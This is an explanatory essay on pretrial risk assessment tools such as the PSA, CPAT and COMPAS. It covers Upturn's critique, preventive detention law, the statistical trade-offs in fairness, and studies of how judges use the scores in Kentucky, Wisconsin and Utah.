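| Released without conditions | 26.9% | 7.5% |

These figures alone don't show the cause. Judges may have departed from the recommendations, perhaps because prosecutors asked for detention more often than planners had assumed. Officials may have made the framework stricter after running the projections. The defendants may have differed from those in the historical data, for instance if police released more people with a summons and took only the more serious cases to jail.

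None of these explanations requires an error in the PSA's formula, so the example supports the argument about frameworks better than the one about zombie predictions. Anyone who checked only the tool's accuracy would have missed a more than threefold difference in detention. But the difference doesn't show that New Jersey jailed more people than before, since many defendants under the old system had stayed in jail because they couldn't afford bail.

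Mesa County's bond guidelines relied partly on the CPAT. In March 2021 the district's chief judge cancelled them in *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)* (Flynn, 2021), after the ACLU of Colorado alleged that the tool discriminated against Black and homeless people. He cited the allegations without ruling on them. The order left other parts of the system in place, so pretrial staff could still make recommendations and judges could still consider any information they thought appropriate.

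### Could scores make preventive detention more acceptable?

For most of American history, the main legal purpose of bail was to bring the accused back to court. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court first upheld a federal law that let judges jail adults before trial as a danger to the public. A judge had used the 1984 law to jail two alleged leaders of the Genovese crime family, who argued that they were being punished for crimes they had not committed.

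The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that detention to protect the public was regulation, not punishment, and stressed the statute's limits. The law applied to serious charges and gave the accused a hearing with a lawyer. Prosecutors had to show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release could keep others reasonably safe.

Koepke and Robinson feared that risk scores would weaken those limits in practice. "Dangerousness" has no settled definition, but a score makes it look like something an expert has measured. A judge may find it easier to justify detaining someone labeled "high risk" than to defend a hunch, and legislators may be more willing to expand detention if they believe science can identify the right people. Courts might then see less reason to revisit *Salerno*.

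The CPAT gives some support to the first step of this argument, because its scores are of very little use in predicting violence. In Terranova and Ward's 2015–16 sample, only 51 people, or 1.6 percent, were arrested for a violent offence while free before trial. The study's summary describes the CPAT as valid for every outcome, but the AUC for violent arrests was 0.54, with a margin of error from 0.45 to 0.63, a range that includes the 0.5 expected from chance. Even if a better tool could find a group with three times the average risk, about 95 percent of that group would not be arrested for violence.

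The same numbers could also help a defendant, because a judge who learns that fewer than 2 in 100 released people are arrested for violence may be less inclined to detain the next person. The effect of scores on detention therefore depends on whether the judge sees a percentage or a label, and on what the framework recommends. "Danger Ahead" warned about where the law might go, and the Colorado and New Jersey figures can't confirm that warning.

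### What Koepke and Robinson proposed instead

"Danger Ahead" favors starting with reforms that need no tool. Courts can send text reminders to everyone without scoring anyone first, and legislatures can restrict money bail directly. Upturn took the same position in a brief urging the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania not to order a risk assessment tool for Philadelphia as a bail reform measure.

Where a tool remains in use, Koepke and Robinson want developers to build it from recent local data and recalibrate it regularly. The CPAT's history supports this advice even though zombie predictions may not explain its errors, because refitting a tool corrects an inflated estimate whatever the cause. Supporters of the tools accept much of this. Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform* (2023) summarises a review that favours continued use but recommends testing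 regularly whether the tools are accurate, whether different staff reach the same score, and whether predictions work equally well across racial, gender and other groups.

Colorado also shows how slow the process can be. The CPAT dates from 2012, and 25 of the state's 64 counties were using it by October 2017, before Terranova and Ward began their study, which took two and a half years. In a presentation on implementing the CPAT-R, Adams County (2024) relied on Terranova and Ward's pilot, which had ended five years earlier and had not included Adams. Those data were neither recent nor local by the standard in "Danger Ahead".

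Koepke and Robinson's remaining proposals concern the framework. Officials would set it in public, so that residents could argue over how much risk justifies restricting someone's freedom, and it would never recommend detention. A prosecutor who wanted to keep someone in jail would then have to persuade the judge with evidence about that person, without a recommendation drawn from other people's records.

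## Do pretrial tools widen racial disparities or jail more people?

The zombie prediction argument applies to defendants of every race. "Danger Ahead" was more guarded on racial disparities, saying only that the tools "cannot safely be assumed" to reduce inequity. Within two years, Upturn opposed the tools outright. Studies of courts that use them have mostly found modest effects on judges' decisions, and their findings on racial disparities conflict.

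### From doubt to opposition

On 30 July 2018, civil rights, technology and community organisations published a joint statement on pretrial tools. The Leadership Conference's *Pretrial Risk Assessments* lists 119 signatories, including the ACLU, the NAACP and many local bail funds. As in 2016, Upturn worked on the text but did not sign it. Robinson and Koepke later wrote that they had helped to research and develop the statement. Robinson also spoke for Upturn at the launch. According to The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, he objected that the tools' data can't predict violence or flight, but he did not discuss race.

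The signatories wanted courts to end money bail and release most defendants without using a tool. Since many courts already had one, the signatories also set conditions for its use. They said a tool should help reduce racial disparities and never recommend detention. It should report a defendant's chance of success, not failure, and defence lawyers should be able to inspect and challenge it. A prosecutor who wanted to jail someone would have to prove a specific danger or risk of flight at a prompt hearing. If a tool did not by itself produce a measurable drop in the number of people detained, courts should stop using it until it was recalibrated.

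The signatories made a milder claim about race than the 2016 coalition had made in its policing statement. They said that pretrial tools "threaten to" intensify unwarranted discrepancies, while the coalition had written "will".

Late in 2018, Upturn and several partners commented on draft court rules for Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), a California law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. In *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, which Koepke published for the group, they accepted that scores might help courts identify people to release immediately, but rejected any use of scores to justify detention. Before jailing someone, a judge must decide whether any conditions of release would be enough to protect others and bring the defendant back to court. A score estimates the risk if nobody offers the defendant any help, so it doesn't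 show whether such conditions would be enough.

The December 2019 brief *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* attributes the view that tools should play "no role at all" to advocates rather than to Upturn. Robinson and Koepke wrote that they were not necessarily trying to persuade anyone of that view. They thought it was unclear whether tools typically produce large, lasting reductions in jailing, and they saw no evidence that tools make the public less safe. They also knew of no tool that had been cleared of the suspicion that it wrongly flags more Black than white defendants who would succeed on release.

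A month later Upturn made the broader argument in its own name, in a brief to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. The court had asked a special master to investigate bail in Philadelphia, and the special master had recommended a tool although neither side in the case wanted one. Upturn (2020) called the tools "inherently flawed because they learn from, forecast, and reinforce long-standing racial disparities". Elsewhere in the brief, Upturn argued only that the available evidence gave no reason to assume a tool would reduce jailing or racial disparities. A lack of good evidence is enough to support that weaker claim, but to show that tools "reinforce" disparities, Upturn needed evidence of what judges do with them.

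### How unequal policing affects a score

Police records can enter a pretrial tool twice. A person's criminal history raises the score, and a new arrest is one of the outcomes the score predicts.

Sandra Mayson, a law professor whom Robinson and Koepke quote, drew on her time as a public defender in New Orleans to explain the first problem. Police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", so she could infer little from a Black client's three past arrests. For a white man, three arrests were unusual and suggested that something was really wrong. A tool that counts arrests and ignores race would give both men the same points. The PSA partly avoids this problem because its criminal history items are mainly convictions and missed court dates, although policing and plea bargaining affect who gets convicted.

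If the distortion were only in the inputs, researchers could detect it, because Black defendants would be rearrested less often than white defendants with the same score. Robinson and Koepke accept that several widely used tools show no such gap. But this comparison relies on new arrests, and if police also arrest Black people more readily after their release, the second distortion can hide the first. A tool can then be well calibrated for arrests and still predict behavior poorly.

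How much this matters depends on the outcome the tool predicts. Upturn noted that racial gaps in arrests are largest for drug and low-level offences, so they affect forecasts of any rearrest more than forecasts of violent arrest. Missed court dates do not depend on a police officer's decision, though a defendant without a car or paid leave is more likely to miss one.

### Why a calibrated tool can still look biased

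Better arrest data would not end the argument, because people mean different things by "biased". Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 500 | 200 |
| High scorers later rearrested | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Low scorers later rearrested | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| People never rearrested | 600 | 720 |
| High scorers among those never rearrested | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

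The tool is fair in the sense that a high score means a 60 percent chance of rearrest in both groups. But among people who would not have been rearrested, those in the first group are three times as likely to get a high score as those in the second. The opposite error also favours the second group. Among people who were rearrested, the tool gave a low score to 25 percent of the first group and 57 percent of the second.

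The gap arises because police rearrested 40 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second. Alexandra Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relationship as a formula:

*f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)*

Here *f* is the share of people never rearrested who scored high, *p* is the group's overall rearrest rate, *v* is the share of high scorers who are rearrested, and *m* is the share of rearrested people who scored low. If *v* is the same for both groups but *p* differs, then *f* and *m* can't both be the same unless the tool predicts perfectly. The formula also doesn't show why *p* differs. The same table could result if both groups offended equally often and police caught offenders in the first group about 1.4 times as often as in the second.

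The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, was about this issue. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica's reporters compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with records from the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, because ProPublica was comparing the last row of a table like the one above, and Northpointe was comparing the second and third.

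Unequal error rates do not by themselves prove that a tool treats similar people differently. Any group with a higher rearrest rate will tend to have more people above the cut-off, including more who are not rearrested. But if a "high risk" rating leads to jail, the tool's mistakes will jail people who would not have been rearrested, and in Broward County the people wrongly rated high risk were disproportionately Black.

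A court could even out the errors by setting a higher cut-off for the first group. Two defendants with the same estimated risk would then get different labels because of their race. Upturn acknowledged that judges would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

### Would judges do better without a tool?

Judges without a tool also jail people who would have come back to court, and nobody publishes their error rates by race. Supporters therefore argue that the tools should be compared with these judges, not with a perfectly fair system. A flawed tool could still reduce disparities if judges' own decisions produced larger ones.

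Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known attempt at that comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on several years of New York City arrests and simulated letting it choose whom to release. In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce failures by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more failures. With a suitable constraint, it could also reduce racial disparities while keeping most of these gains.

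The main difficulty was that nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers relied on some judges being stricter than others despite seeing similar cases. They had the algorithm pick additional defendants to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, then compared the results with those of stricter judges.

The simulation shows that judges often jail the wrong people, at least as measured by missed court dates, its main outcome. It is weaker evidence for the tools courts actually use. Its algorithm used machine learning, while most pretrial tools are short checklists. The algorithm also made every decision, whereas a real judge can ignore the score.

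### What happened when judges got the scores

An early large-scale test came in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million cases to compare decisions before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and these changes faded as judges returned to old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends across regions.

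In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) found that after the law, judges in the same state were 10 percent more likely to override the recommendation against money bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. There was no such gap for low-risk defendants. Upturn cited this as evidence that even a perfectly designed tool could worsen inequity.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Albright looked at the type of bail judges first set, while Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail. Region matters to both. Albright found that judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often, which would widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. But geography can't fully explain the racial gap in how often judges overrode the formula's recommendations of leniency, because that gap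 remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge.

Bo Cowgill's *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018) isolated the effect of COMPAS risk labels by comparing defendants just above and just below a cut-off, who had nearly the same risk but different labels. Crossing from low to medium added about two weeks in jail on the general scale and almost a month on the violence scale. The violence label added two months for Black defendants and had no statistically significant effect for white defendants. This is good evidence that labels affect judges, and that the same label can add more jail time for a Black defendant. The comparison can't show whether COMPAS increased jailing overall, since people just below the line may have spent less time in jail than they would have with no tool.

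Upturn's brief also relied on a study of sentencing, which takes place after conviction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined a Virginia tool meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Overall incarceration did not fall. In the courts that seemed to use the tool most, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about four percentage points and their sentences grew about 17 percent longer, both relative to white defendants. The incarceration result was on the edge of statistical significance. The scores differed by race, and judges were also more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with high scores.

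The most dramatic results were in New Jersey, where the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44 percent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Upturn quoted the state judiciary's finding that the racial makeup of defendants in jail "remained similar". Far fewer Black defendants were therefore in jail, but they still made up about the same share of the total.

It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the PSA, because it took effect together with the state's bail reform and the jail population had started to fall a year earlier. Other places have the same problem. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, also trained its judges and changed its leadership when it adopted the PSA, and evaluators measured all the changes together. A 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which Robinson and Koepke cite, rated the overall evidence that tools reduce incarceration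 as weak.

A randomised trial can separate a tool's effects from those of the reforms around it. In a 30-month trial that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017, judges received the PSA in some cases but not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment essentially random. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour, and little effect on existing racial differences.

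A second analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the PSA did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Automatically following the PSA's recommendations would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made, with or without the tool. The PSA also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. In this county, at least, the judges were a better safeguard against racial disparity than the tool, which is the opposite of what supporters had hoped and of what Albright found in Kentucky.

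It is hard to generalize from a handful of judges in one county. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate additional judges with different biases and examine how they would change the PSA's estimated effect.

A larger trial in Utah has since produced a clearer change. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. About half of the files, chosen at random, included the PSA. According to totals calculated from the published figures, judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the PSA and 23.6 percent when they did. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 16 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second were rearrested within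 two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The PSA made Utah's judges somewhat more lenient, apparently without much effect on crime, but they still ignored most of its advice. When the PSA's framework recommended release, judges who saw the recommendation required cash bail 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for judges who did not see it. These figures don't measure how many more people went home, since some defendants can pay bail and others stay in jail for unrelated reasons. They also combine defendants of all races, so they don't measure racial disparities. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the PSA, partly funded the research.

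Imai and colleagues nevertheless share one of Upturn's objections. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, but the judge needs to know what bail would change. Some high-risk defendants would be rearrested with or without bail, while others might be rearrested only if the judge imposed it. The researchers propose scores that compare the likely results of each decision, though they have not built one for courts to use.

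### How reformers and lawmakers responded

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted the tools for years, once published a paper titled "Pretrial Risk Assessment Can Produce Race-Neutral Results." In February 2020 it withdrew its support, citing racial inequity. Chicago Policy Review reports that many other reform advocates who first welcomed the tools now want to abolish them. Arnold Ventures continued to support the PSA but agreed with critics that judges should not detain anyone on the basis of a score.

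California's S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail industry forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law. Some civil rights groups had also opposed it because of its risk scores and the wide power to detain. The vote therefore can't be read as a verdict on the tools alone, and it left money bail in place. Robinson and Koepke had written that opposition to the tools "is not an endorsement of the status quo". *Pa. Bail Reformers Look For Hope After High Court Loss* (Fair, 2020) reported that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also rejected calls for wholesale bail reform in the Philadelphia case.

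Illinois came closer to what the 2018 signatories wanted. In September 2023 it became the first state to abolish money bail entirely. Prosecutors who want to detain someone must now ask for a hearing and prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. Judges may still consult a risk assessment tool when they set conditions of release, but may not deny release because of a score alone. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that jail populations fell during the first year.
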